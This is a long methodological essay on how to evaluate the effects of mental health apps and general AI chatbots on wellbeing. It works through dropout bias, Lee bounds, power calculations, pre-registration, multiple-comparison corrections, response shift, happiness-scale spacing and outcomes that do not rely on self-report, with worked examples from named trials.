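### How many people leave

*Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent dropout figures for mental health apps. Across 169 trials with 41,807 participants, average dropout was 28.0% in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups by the end of the programmes, which lasted about six weeks on average. The researchers rated only 47% of the trials as having a low risk of bias from dropout.

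Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024) pooled 41 trials of mental health chatbots in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* and found that 22% of people in the chatbot groups dropped out. The dropout rate was 18% in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones. In the longer trials, the odds of dropping out were about a third higher in the chatbot groups than in the comparison groups. The researchers searched for trials in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the rates may differ for newer systems.

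The difference in dropout between groups depends on what the comparison group gets. Goldberg and colleagues reanalysed 36 trials that compared an app with a waiting list or no treatment, and found that app users had about twice the odds of dropping out. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis by Linardon and Fuller-Tyszkiewicz, in which the difference nearly disappeared when the comparison group had an active control (odds ratio 1.13, interval 0.91 to 1.42). An active control may therefore reduce bias from dropout as well as from attention and expectation.

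Some AI trials have kept nearly all their participants. Luettgau and colleagues apparently retained about 95% in their trial of AI advice, which asked for only one conversation and a few surveys. At that rate, dropout can bias the result only slightly. Even if the missing 5% of one group were one SD worse off than the rest, the group's average would be wrong by only 0.05 SD.

In the Mexican trial, Angelucci and colleagues got survey answers from 95% of the control group at one month, 94% at two months and 82% at six. The rates for women with the app were within 2 percentage points of these. But women with the app were 9 points more likely to leave the weekly text messages about mood unanswered, perhaps because the app's diary already prompted them to record how they felt. So even when two groups have similar survey dropout, missing answers may still bias other outcomes in the trial.

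### A trial that lost its more distressed participants

Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, randomly assigned 285 adults in Hong Kong to use ten short chatbots, one a day, or to join a waiting list. Each chatbot followed fixed rules and covered one topic, such as anger, stress or loneliness, in 10 to 15 minutes.

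After ten days, 16% of the chatbot group and 9% of the waiting list were missing. By the final survey, 27% of the chatbot group were missing but still only 9% of the waiting list, perhaps because those people were still waiting for their chatbots. Across both groups, those missing at the end had started the trial with more severe symptoms, averaging 9.6 on the PHQ-9 depression scale, compared with 7.0 for those who stayed, and 11.2 on the GAD-7 anxiety scale, compared with 7.3.

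Among people in the chatbot group who answered, the average depression score fell from 7.8 at the start to 6.9 at the end. Tong and colleagues also fitted a model that used the earlier answers of people who later left, and the estimated final score was 7.3. So about half of the apparent improvement came from the more depressed participants leaving.

In the same model, depression in the two groups differed by only 0.05 points at the end, with an interval from −1.3 to 1.2, so dropout did not create a false benefit here. But the model can't account for anything people never reported, such as a decline after their last survey. The researchers also don't know why people left, because they didn't run an exit survey.

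### The usual repairs

| Method | What researchers do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Complete cases | Compare only the people who answered | In each group, those who left would have scored the same on average as those who stayed |
| Multiple imputation | Predict each missing score many times from recorded answers, with some random variation, and combine the results | Those who left would have scored like those who stayed and had similar recorded answers |
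| Full-information likelihood | Fit one model to all the answers people gave, including early answers from those who later left | The same as for multiple imputation |
| Inverse probability weights | Give more weight to people who stayed but resemble those who left | The same again, and the researchers have correctly estimated each person's chance of staying |

The last three methods assume what statisticians call "missing at random". Despite the name, dropout can depend on anything the researchers recorded, such as age or initial depression. The assumption fails if, among people with the same recorded answers, dropout still depends on the missing score.

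Researchers can't check this assumption from the trial's data. Two women might start with the same depression score and give identical answers after ten days, but then one completes the final survey and the other drops out. The data would be the same whether the second woman recovered or got much worse. A larger trial wouldn't solve this, because the final scores of the people who dropped out would still be missing.

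Researchers can, however, test how wrong the assumption that scores are missing at random would have to be to change the conclusion. Goldberg and colleagues did this with a trial of a meditation app in which 60% of the app group and 42% of the waiting list missed the final survey. Under that assumption, the app reduced distress by 0.34 SD. The researchers then assumed that everyone who missed the survey was worse off than their model predicted. The app's benefit was still statistically significant if these people were about 0.5 SD worse off, but not if the difference was about 0.7 SD.

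That result may be too reassuring, because the researchers added the same amount to the missing scores in both groups, and much of the change cancelled out when the groups were compared. The main worry is that people leave an app group for different reasons than they leave a waiting list. Suppose the model's predictions were accurate for those who left the waiting list, but those who left the app group did worse than predicted. By the rule above, a shortfall of 0.57 SD among those who left the app group would remove the whole benefit, since 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.34.

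None of the 36 app trials in the review included a sensitivity analysis of this kind, although half used multiple imputation or a likelihood method.

### How far dropout could move the AI deactivation result

In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, dropout was uneven in the other direction. Of the people asked to give up AI for two weeks, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of those asked to give it up for one day. The researchers had chosen a one-day control group partly to avoid uneven dropout. It may have occurred anyway because the two-week group could earn a far larger bonus.

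Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, give a range for how far uneven dropout could have changed a result. The calculation below is an illustration based on the published response rates, and Zhao and colleagues do not report these bounds.

The method relies on an assumption called monotonicity. Here, it means that anyone who would complete the final survey in the one-day group would also complete it in the two-week group. If so, the two-week group's completers include some extra people who would have dropped out of the one-day group. Their share is:

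(85.9 − 74.3) ÷ 85.9 = 0.135

Removing about 36 of the 263 people who completed the survey (13.5%) would make the groups comparable again, but nobody knows which people to remove. Researchers therefore estimate the effect twice, once without the 13.5% who scored highest and once without the 13.5% who scored lowest. The effect on people who would have completed the survey whichever group they were in lies between the two estimates, apart from the usual margin of error.

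If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top or bottom 13.5% moves the average of the rest by 0.25 SD. Taking the estimated effect on loneliness, −0.10 SD, as the difference at the final survey, the bounds are:

−0.10 − 0.25 = −0.35 SD

−0.10 + 0.25 = +0.15 SD

So two weeks without AI could have reduced loneliness by about a third of an SD or increased it somewhat.

Adjusting for loneliness at the start narrows this range, because trimming then affects only the differences that starting scores don't explain. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, the SD of those remaining differences is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of the original. Trimming then moves the average by 0.15 SD instead of 0.25, and the bounds become −0.25 and +0.05 SD, a range that still includes zero.

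These bounds describe extreme cases, in which the extra 36 people were all either the loneliest or the least lonely. To explain the entire effect, they would have to be 0.74 SD (0.10 ÷ 0.135) less lonely than the other completers in their group, after adjustment for starting scores. That seems like a large gap for people who may have stayed mainly for the money. A gap of 0.2 SD is more plausible and would explain about 0.03 of the 0.10 SD. So dropout is unlikely to account for the whole result, but it may have exaggerated it.

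The monotonicity assumption could also be wrong. Some people would give up AI for a day and answer every survey, but abandon the study during a second week without it. The bounds would then be unreliable.

Zhao and colleagues used full-information likelihood for their main estimates and checked them with inverse probability weights, which gave estimates similar in size and direction. This makes it less likely that the result depends on the details of one model. But both methods assume that scores are missing at random, so their agreement is little evidence that the assumption holds.

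Angelucci and colleagues used Lee bounds for their weekly mood data. The app's effect on choosing a happy emoji peaked at about 20 percentage points. If the gap in response rates was also about 9 points at that time, a rough calculation suggests that trimming would remove less than 10 of those 20 points. So the peak effect looks too large for uneven dropout to explain, as long as monotonicity holds.

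### Keeping people in the study

Researchers can do the most about dropout before they assign anyone to a group. In a run-in period, all volunteers answer surveys for a week or two, and only those who keep answering are randomly assigned to groups. People who would have dropped out early then do so before there are groups to unbalance. The drawback is that the results apply to a more conscientious sample. The run-in should include only the surveys, because including the chatbot would screen out people who dislike it.

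Before randomisation, Angelucci and colleagues asked 2,184 women to sign a pledge to take part, and 1,964 signed. The other 220 left before being assigned to a group, so losing them could not bias the comparison. The pledge may also have made the women who signed it more likely to keep answering, but this can't be tested because everyone in the trial had signed.

Payment may help too. *Differential attrition and engagement in randomized controlled trials*, a review of workplace mental health programmes, found that compensation may influence dropout. Researchers should pay participants for answering the surveys and tell them that the money doesn't depend on using the chatbot. Otherwise, someone who stops using it also loses a reason to answer. The payment probably has to be substantial, since Tong and colleagues offered about $6.50 for each valid questionnaire and still lost more than a quarter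 of the chatbot group.

A deactivation experiment has to pay people to stay off AI, but its researchers could offer both groups the same large payment for the final survey, so that the one-day group has nearly as much reason to finish as the other group.

Finally, researchers should keep surveying people who quit the product. In Zhang and colleagues' year-long panel of Character.AI users, 108 people who answered the follow-up survey, about a quarter of the total, no longer used chatbots. A different method of contact can also help. In *Effects of the Digital App "Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia"*, a trial of an app for people with memory problems, researchers conducted 18% of the final follow-ups by telephone. They still lost about 40% of participants, many during the COVID-19 pandemic.

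When people stop answering, researchers can phone 50 of them, chosen at random, from each group and offer a much larger payment for a two-minute questionnaire. If most agree, their answers show how the people who left are doing, which no statistical adjustment can do.

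## Sample size, small effects and pre-registration

A trial with too few participants can miss a real benefit, even if all of them answer the final survey. The number needed depends mainly on the size of the effect, which is probably small for a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

### What size of effect is plausible

Angelucci and colleagues gathered benchmarks from therapy and other apps to judge the size of their own result. The table lists these alongside two experiments, by Zhao and colleagues and by Allcott and colleagues, in which people gave up a technology.

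| What people did | Outcome | Improvement (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | Depression | 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the meta-analysis |
| Five group sessions with lay leaders, in Mexico and India | Mental health | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| AI mental health tools, mostly in small trials | Wellbeing | 0.3 |
| Access to the Mindsurf app in Mexico | Mental health | 0.29 |
| Two weeks without AI assistants | Loneliness | 0.10 |
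| Six weeks off Facebook | Happiness, depression and anxiety | 0.06 |

The therapies and apps aim directly at distress, whereas people use a general assistant mostly for other things. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which practical guidance, information and writing made up 77% of use, and relationships or personal reflection only 1.9%. If such an assistant raised average wellbeing by 0.3 SD, it would help people who use it for tasks like spreadsheets about as much as therapy helps people with depression. An effect of 0.05 to 0.1 SD, positive or negative, seems a more sensible guess.

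An effect of 0.05 SD is about one point out of 100 on the WHO-5. Hardly any user would notice it, but it could still matter across many users. If scores follow a bell curve with the German average of 68 and SD of 23, about 21.7% of people score below 50, the cut-off for poor wellbeing. Raising everyone's score by 0.05 SD would cut that share to about 20.3%, which is 1.4 million fewer people for every 100 million users. A harm of the same size would add about as many. An average gain of 0.05 SD could also come from a gain of 0.5 SD for one user in ten and no change for the rest.

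### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. They usually test at the 5% level, so if the true effect is zero, they have a 5% chance of a false positive.

The sample size follows from these two choices. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2 ÷ n), in SD units. The difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so for 80% of them to clear that threshold, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it:

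effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ n)

Solving for n gives:

people per group = 2 × 2.8² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

| True effect | People per group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 175 | 350 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 12,560 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants. A general assistant is likely to have a smaller effect on wellbeing than a therapy app, so a trial large enough to test the app is often far too small to test the assistant.

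Adjusting for participants' starting scores can considerably reduce the sample needed. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.6, the adjustment removes 0.6², or 36%, of the variation in final scores, and the number needed per group falls from 1,570 to 1,570 × 0.64 = 1,005. The wellbeing score in Luettgau and colleagues' trial of AI advice was much more stable, with correlations of at least 0.89 between surveys. At 0.89, about 330 people per group would be enough, although a score that stable may also be slow to reflect a real change.

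Dropout raises the required sample size further. If 20% of people leave, researchers have to start with 1,005 ÷ 0.8, or about 1,260 per group. The extra people restore the lost precision, but they don't correct any bias that arises because the people who left differ from those who stayed.

Partial use requires a larger sample. If only half of the people with access use the assistant, and nobody in the control group does, a benefit of 0.1 SD to users shrinks to 0.05 SD in an intention-to-treat analysis. The required sample then rises from 1,260 to about 5,000 per group. In the Mexican trial, where 87% of women with access downloaded the app, the same calculation adds only about a third to the sample.

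A French trial comes closer to the necessary size. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, plan to recruit 10,000 adults and ask a random half to talk to an AI about personal matters every day for 28 days. The other half will carry on as usual. With 20% dropout, 4,000 people would remain in each group, and the minimum detectable effect (the smallest true effect the study would probably find) would be about 0.06 SD. But participants choose their own AI tool and record their own use. If the request changes the habits of only half of the people asked, the conversations would have to improve their wellbeing by about 0.12 SD for the trial to detect it.

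### Why small trials exaggerate

A small trial that reaches significance will usually overstate the effect. Angelucci and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of AI mental health tools in which the median trial had 148 participants. Suppose a trial of that size has 74 people in each group and the true effect is 0.1 SD. The difference between the groups has to reach 1.96 × √(2 ÷ 74) = 0.32 SD to be significant, so any significant benefit the trial finds will be more than three times the true effect.

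About 9% of such trials would reach significance. Among the significant trials that found a benefit, the average estimated benefit would be 0.40 SD, and about one in 18 significant results would point towards harm. If journals and newspapers mostly report the significant trials, readers will mostly see effects of around 0.4 SD for a product whose true effect is 0.1 SD.

The average effect on wellbeing in that meta-analysis, 0.3 SD, might therefore be too high. But Angelucci and colleagues found about the same effect in a trial 13 times as large as the median trial, so exaggeration in small trials is probably not the main reason for the figure. Placebo or demand effects could have inflated both estimates, since a large sample doesn't remove them.

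The deactivation study by Zhao and colleagues is a milder case. They recruited 625 people to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, and reported that two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.099 SD (p = 0.028). They could detect a smaller effect than planned because they analysed up to five surveys from each person. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD, and so a minimum detectable effect of about 0.13 SD.

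The estimate of 0.099 is only just past the threshold for significance, which was about 0.088. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, a study this precise would reach significance about one time in five, and the significant estimates would average 0.11. So the published figure is roughly what we'd expect even if the true effect were half as large. Anyone who repeats the experiment should plan for 0.05 SD, because a sample chosen to detect 0.10 would have only about a 30% chance of detecting 0.05.

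### When finding no difference is informative

A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect worth having or that the trial was too small to find one. To tell these apart, researchers can decide in advance on the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would change a decision. That threshold depends on the product. A gain of 0.05 SD might justify keeping a free assistant that people already use, but not an app that takes half an hour a day and costs a health service money.

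An equivalence test starts from the assumption that there is a meaningful effect and checks whether the data rule it out. If the smallest effect of interest is 0.1 SD, researchers test whether they can reject both a benefit and a harm of at least that size, by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and +0.1. If the true effect is zero, 80% power requires about 17.1 ÷ 0.1², or 1,710 people per group before adjusting for starting scores. This is slightly more than it takes to detect an effect of 0.1 SD.

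Luettgau and colleagues based their sample size on similar studies rather than a formal power analysis, and they didn't run an equivalence test. Their null result is still informative. At follow-up, the 95% interval for the effect of personal advice compared with hobby chat ran from −0.07 to 0.04. If one unit is about one SD, this rules out an effect of 0.1 SD in either direction and a benefit of 0.05 SD, but not a harm of 0.05 SD. The hobby group had only about 256 people, so the interval would have been more than twice as wide if the score had been less stable.

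The trial of ChatMind by Kuta and colleagues, with 147 people in three groups, was too small to show whether the app improves wellbeing. The ChatMind group did 0.12 SD better on wellbeing than the group that only took surveys, and by a rough calculation the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to +0.5 SD. ChatMind could therefore have made people worse off, done nothing or helped more than the Mexican app. The researchers had planned for an effect of 1.24 SD, which by the formula requires only about ten people per group. They describe the trial as a pilot, and it was a reasonable way to find out whether people would use the app.

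### What a plan has to fix

Researchers who have several outcomes and several ways to analyse them can find a benefit by luck. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, and its makers test five outcomes at two time points. If the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Related questionnaires make the chance somewhat lower, while optional exclusions and adjustments make it higher. This can happen without cheating, because a researcher who believes in the chatbot may sincerely decide, after seeing the data, that loneliness had always been the main outcome.

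Pre-registration prevents this only if the published plan is specific. Fréget and colleagues cover all the main choices.

| Choice | The risk if it stays open | The French plan |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Promoting whichever scale improved | Life satisfaction, loneliness, and happiness and depression yesterday |
| Time point | Reporting the survey with the widest gap | One survey after about 28 days |
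| Statistical model | Adding or dropping adjustments until p falls below 0.05 | Final score, adjusted for the starting score and listed traits such as age and education |
| Exclusions | Removing people who weaken the result | Only those who fail an attention check in the first survey |
| Dropout | Choosing the most flattering repair | People who answered both surveys, with Lee bounds and imputation as checks |
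| Subgroups | Searching until some group benefits | Starting loneliness, remote work, gender, age and relationship status |

The attention check comes before random assignment, so excluding people who fail it can't unbalance the groups. In the ChatMind trial, people were excluded after assignment. Kuta and colleagues assigned 185 people to three groups, then analysed only the 147 eligible people who filled in the first questionnaire. That left 60 people in the ChatGPT group and 44 and 43 in the other two. If the groups started out about equal, far fewer people dropped out of the ChatGPT group than out of the others before the trial had really begun.

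The French plan has weaknesses too. Its three primary outcomes involve five measures, including two of loneliness and two of mood, and it doesn't specify a smallest effect of interest. Fréget and colleagues predict that daily conversations might help people by giving them support or hurt them by encouraging rumination, so a result in either direction will fit one of their hypotheses. This reflects current knowledge, but it makes the choice of outcome more important. If life satisfaction and loneliness both rise, the plan gives no rule for deciding whether the AI helped.

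Subgroup results need particular caution even when researchers plan them. If the French team split its sample in half to compare the effect on lonely people with the effect on everyone else, the minimum detectable difference would double to about 0.12 SD.

### Comparing plans with papers

A reader can check a plan only by comparing it with the finished paper. The public registry entry for the Mexican trial reported in *Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez, 2025) lists as primary outcomes the same four questionnaires that the paper reports. The entry leaves the fields for secondary outcomes and the minimum detectable effect blank, and the full analysis plan is available only on request.

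The sample and survey schedule also changed. The entry originally listed a sample of 4,000 low-income women and surveys at three and six weeks. After an update on 2 November 2025, *Digital Mental Health Care* (2025) listed about 2,000 low- to medium-income women with psychological distress and an extra survey at six months. Recruitment had ended in May, so the new sample size reflected the number of women already recruited.

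According to the paper, the researchers amended their analysis plan before the final round of surveys. The first women to join would have reached six months at about the time of the registry update, so an outsider can't confirm from the public entry alone that the amendment came first. None of this casts much doubt on the main result. With 1,964 women, the minimum detectable effect was about 0.13 SD even without adjusting for starting scores, and the app's effect was more than twice that.

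The results on work deserve less confidence. Angelucci and colleagues report that access to the app raised the share of women working for pay by 3.1 percentage points, from 50%, and improved a combined index of work outcomes by 0.10 SD. They say in their results section that they had not planned to analyse paid work or hours worked, which are two of the index's three parts, but they present the 0.10 SD in the introduction without this qualification. The increase in paid work is worth testing in another trial, especially since hours worked did not change significantly.

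Zhao and colleagues list their departures from the plan in a footnote. They had planned to compare the groups at the final survey, adjusting for starting scores. Their main analysis instead averages over all four surveys during the two weeks and also adjusts for demographic characteristics. The changes are reasonable, since more surveys give more precise estimates and the results were consistent without the extra adjustments.

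The change matters because the loneliness result is close to the threshold for significance. With 500 people at the final survey, and starting scores that correlate at 0.8 with final ones, the planned comparison would have needed a difference of about 0.105 SD to be significant, so a difference of 0.099 SD would have narrowly missed. The weighted check for dropout used the planned model, and its similar estimates support the size of the effect but not its significance. The paper discloses the change, and 0.10 SD is reasonable as a tentative estimate.

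The advice trial is harder to check, because the paper by Luettgau and colleagues mentions no pre-registration. The paper names advice-following as a primary outcome and lists wellbeing separately. The researchers built their 90-item wellbeing score with factor analysis, a method that finds what many answers have in common. They set the analysis to produce a single score, which captured 27% of the variation in the answers. One description of the score includes a sleep questionnaire and another leaves it out. Without a public plan, outsiders can't tell whether the team chose this score before or after seeing the results.

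The researchers derived the weights from answers people gave before the conversation, so the weights couldn't favour either group. Flexible analysis is a smaller worry for the main finding, which was null, because researchers who search through their data usually end up with an effect. It is a bigger worry for the small benefit of personalised advice, since a search could turn up that kind of result.

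### Correcting for many outcomes

Even a fixed plan can include so many outcomes that some will improve by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. Cachia and colleagues reported at least ten outcomes for the Flourish app, so the threshold would be at most 0.005. The five improvements with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05 would not meet it. Still, five such results in ten would be surprising if nothing had changed, unless the students' answers on the different scales were correlated.

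The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when outcomes are correlated, as loneliness and belonging are. Fréget and colleagues plan to use the Romano–Wolf method, which reshuffles or resamples the data to see how often related outcomes cross the threshold together, so it loses less statistical power. For most outcomes, Zhao and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. The improvements in social support and in-person contact remained significant after this correction (adjusted p = 0.037 for both).

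They did not correct the loneliness result for multiple comparisons, because they had registered loneliness and emotional state as two separate hypotheses. That is defensible, but with a Bonferroni correction for the two hypotheses, the loneliness result (p = 0.028) would have missed the 0.025 threshold.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by combining related questionnaires into one index and testing only the index, as Angelucci and colleagues did. An index works best when its parts are expected to move together. If an AI system improved people's mood but made them lonelier, an index combining the two could hide both effects.

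Luettgau and colleagues argue that one of their analyses needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it uses a single Bayesian model. This is not very convincing. Some Bayesian models guard against false alarms by pulling extreme estimates towards the average, but theirs gave each group its own broad starting assumption, which hardly moves the estimates.

### When the developer runs the trial

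A company that tests its own product has more reason to favour a good result and more chances to get one. Suppose it runs 20 small trials of an app that does nothing. Each trial has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the company publishes only that trial, readers will see nothing wrong with it, because they won't know about the other 19.

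Public registration before recruitment lets outsiders count the trials a company started. Campellone and colleagues, who all worked for Woebot Health, registered their trial of two Woebot versions in July 2023, 11 weeks before they began recruiting, and labelled it exploratory. The registry entry for the trial of Kai is dated six weeks after the start date in the paper. Registering that late gives much weaker protection, even if the researchers hadn't looked at any results.

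Registries don't review the plans they store, so a company can register a vague plan or a weak comparison. For a registered report, researchers submit their plan to a journal before collecting data. Reviewers can demand a better control group or a larger sample, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. This agreement removes most of the incentive to search for a significant outcome.

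The main drawback is that review can take months, and an AI company may replace its model in the meantime. Researchers can specify in the plan that the trial will use whichever version is public on the day recruitment starts, and what they will do if the company changes it halfway through. The company could also hand the random assignment, the surveys and the analysis to an independent team with a contractual right to publish. Readers would then have less need to trust the company, which would have a stronger claim if the product worked.

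## Outcomes that do not rest on the user's word

Even a large trial with a fixed plan can reach the wrong conclusion if people's answers change while their lives stay the same. This may happen because of demand effects, or because people use the answer scale differently after weeks of talking about their feelings. Some economists also doubt that answers on such scales can be averaged at all. These are reasons to look for outcomes that don't depend on what users report, though most of those have problems of their own.

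### When the scale changes

A response shift is a change in what a person's answers mean. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives the example of someone who rates their chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then has a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the chronic pain at 5. The chronic pain hasn't changed, but the person now has a worse pain to compare it with.

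Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues (2019), in *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology*, describe three forms:

- recalibration, when an answer such as "rarely" comes to stand for a different level of the symptom
- reprioritisation, when a symptom starts to matter more or less to the overall judgement
- reconceptualisation, when people redefine the thing itself, for example by starting to count bad sleep as part of their depression.

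A chatbot that asks about feelings every evening could lead users to recalibrate their ratings in either direction. One user might learn to notice her anxiety and report more of it. Another might hear that everyone has bad days and start calling a week "fairly good" when he would previously have rated it lower.

Shifts of this kind can be as large as the effects of AI apps. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, mostly of people with health problems. About 16% of the 4,868 effects tested showed a shift, and the median size of recalibration was mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 SD. That range probably overstates the usual shift, because researchers had detected a shift in nearly half of the effects with a known size, compared with 16% of all effects tested.

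The closest evidence for chatbot trials comes from cognitive behavioural therapy, which many mental health apps imitate. *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue* (Müller, Verdam and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed three randomised trials, with 222, 123 and 107 patients. It found response shifts in the therapy groups but not on the waiting lists. For example, "I tire easily" became more central to how cancer and diabetes patients rated their fatigue. But adjusting for these shifts did not change the estimated benefit of therapy in any trial.

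Depression trials are less reassuring. Bulteau, Sauvaget and colleagues (2019), in *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect*, describe a trial with 155 patients who seem to have become more aware of their symptoms during treatment. They therefore reported more depression than they would have by their old standards, so the questionnaire understated their improvement. This happened more after psychotherapy than after medication. A study of 320 adolescents found a shift in the opposite direction, so researchers can't assume that response shift always overstates or always understates a chatbot's benefits.

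Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* that random assignment balances differences in how people use rating scales, but that researchers can ignore those differences only if the treatment leaves scale use unchanged. A chatbot that teaches people to think differently about their feelings may well change how they use the scales.

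### Testing the scale with vignettes

Researchers can test for recalibration with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people. Participants rate each person on the same scale they use for themselves. A vignette might read, "Maria sleeps badly three nights a week, sees a friend most weekends and often worries about money." The description is the same in every survey, so if participants start rating Maria's life higher, their use of the scale may have changed.

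Suppose both groups in a trial initially rate their own lives at 50 out of 100 on average. After two months, the chatbot group averages 58 and the control group 53. Meanwhile, the chatbot group's average rating of Maria rises from 45 to 48, and the control group's stays at 45.

apparent effect on wellbeing = 58 − 53 = 5 points

change in scale use = (48 − 45) − (45 − 45) = 3 points

adjusted effect = 5 − 3 = 2 points

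*Slipping anchor?* sets out the two assumptions behind this calculation. Everyone must understand the vignette as describing the same state, and people must rate Maria by the same standards they apply to themselves. Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues tested the second assumption in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*. They had people describe and rate their own health, then later asked them to rate vignettes that were really descriptions of themselves. If people apply the same standards to others, the two ratings should agree.

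Both assumptions could fail in a chatbot trial. A user whose mood has improved might imagine Maria's life more cheerfully, so subtracting the 3 points would remove part of a real benefit. Vignettes also don't detect demand effects, because a participant who wants to please the researchers has no reason to exaggerate how well Maria is doing.

Benjamin and colleagues also ask visual questions that don't involve imaginary people, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. In their survey, about three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to many kinds of question. Circle ratings can show that someone now gives higher numbers to everything, but not that she has changed her standards for anxiety alone, which seems the more likely result of talking to a chatbot about anxiety. A careful trial would use both visual questions and questions about imaginary people, and report the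 result with and without adjusting for scale use.

### Can happiness scores be averaged?

Even if nobody changes how they use the scale, averaging the answers treats the steps between them as equal. Suppose people in a trial can call themselves "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy", and they answer as follows.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 20% | 60% | 20% |
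| Chatbot group | 25% | 45% | 30% |

Scoring the answers 1, 2 and 3 gives the chatbot group an average of 2.05 and the control group 2.00. But the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" may be three times as large as the next one. Scoring the same answers 0, 3 and 4 to reflect this gives the chatbot group 2.55 and the control group 2.60, which turns a small benefit into a small harm.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this problem affects nearly all research on happiness, because each answer covers a range of feelings and researchers don't know how people are spread within it. One of their examples is Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. Bond and Lang show that whether moving made people happier depends on whether happiness follows a bell curve or a lognormal curve, which has a long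 tail of very happy people.

The replies accept the mathematics but dispute how much it matters in practice. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, argue that a result usually reverses only if people use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests they don't. *A Happy Probability* (2024) similarly suggests asking how close the scale's steps are to equal, since small departures may make no practical difference.

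In experiments reported in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) found that people use wellbeing scales unevenly, but only mildly so. They also reanalysed 72 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals. About 20% of the results could change sign if people used the scale as unevenly as the experiments made plausible, and about 60% could if the steps between points on the scale could be any size. The risk was lower in studies that used natural experiments or other outside sources of variation.

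They also give a simple check. A result can't change sign if the treatment moves people in the same direction at every cut-off on the scale. The invented chatbot fails this check because it puts more people in both the top and the bottom category. The Mexican app seems to pass it, since Angelucci and colleagues found that access shifted the whole distribution of scores towards better mental health. (The check still assumes that differences hidden within each answer don't outweigh the differences between answers.)

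Bond and Lang's criticism therefore seems a minor threat to the direction of the Mexican result, and a bigger one to weaker findings. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 often lost significance under plausible spacing. The p-value for the effect of two weeks without AI on loneliness is in that range, as are those for several of the gains with the Flourish app. Comparisons of effect size are even less reliable. The estimated income needed to make up for unemployment could vary tenfold, so a claim that the happiness a chatbot adds is worth a certain sum per year deserves little trust.

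### Questions about behaviour

People give more concrete answers when asked what they did rather than how they felt, but those answers are still self-reports. Most of the outcomes in the Mexican trial that sound objective are self-reports of what people did.

| Self-report | A record of the same thing |
|---|---|
| Bedtime and waking time | Movement from a wristband |
| Days of missed work | The employer's attendance records |
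| Visits to a therapist | Insurance or clinic records |
| Time on social media | The phone's usage log |

People's answers to questions about their behaviour can be fairly accurate on average. Angelucci and colleagues cite a trial in India by Bessone and colleagues (2021), in which people reported their time in bed accurately when checked against a wristband, but overestimated how long they slept. Angelucci and colleagues argue that any such error is unlikely to differ between their two groups. But their app taught sleep routines, so women with access knew what a good bedtime was and may have been more inclined to report one. Putting wristbands on a random fifth of the women in each group would have tested this.

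### What a substitute has to do

A record is useful as a substitute for wellbeing only if the AI system changes it by changing wellbeing:

effect on the substitute = effect on wellbeing × influence of wellbeing on the substitute + effect by any other route

The last term has to be zero. A correlation between the substitute and wellbeing in ordinary life doesn't show that it is.

Fewer doctor visits would not show that a chatbot made its users happier, even if unhappy people do see their doctors more often. Suppose a trial finds that people with a chatbot make three visits a year while the control group makes four. The chatbot users may have asked it about their rashes and headaches instead of making an appointment. Their wellbeing could be unchanged, or worse if one of the headaches needed a doctor.

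Counting therapy visits as a sign of distress can also make a helpful app look harmful. In Mexico, women with the app reported more visits to therapists while their mental health improved.

A substitute for self-report also has to respond to changes in wellbeing strongly enough for a trial to detect. Otherwise, the trial will find no change in the substitute whether or not wellbeing improved.

### Friends and family

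Reports by people who know the user are probably the best alternative to self-report, because they are about wellbeing itself. Across 44 samples with 8,897 people, self-ratings and ratings by others correlated at 0.42 on average. Agreement was higher for life satisfaction than for negative feelings, and higher when several people rated the same person.

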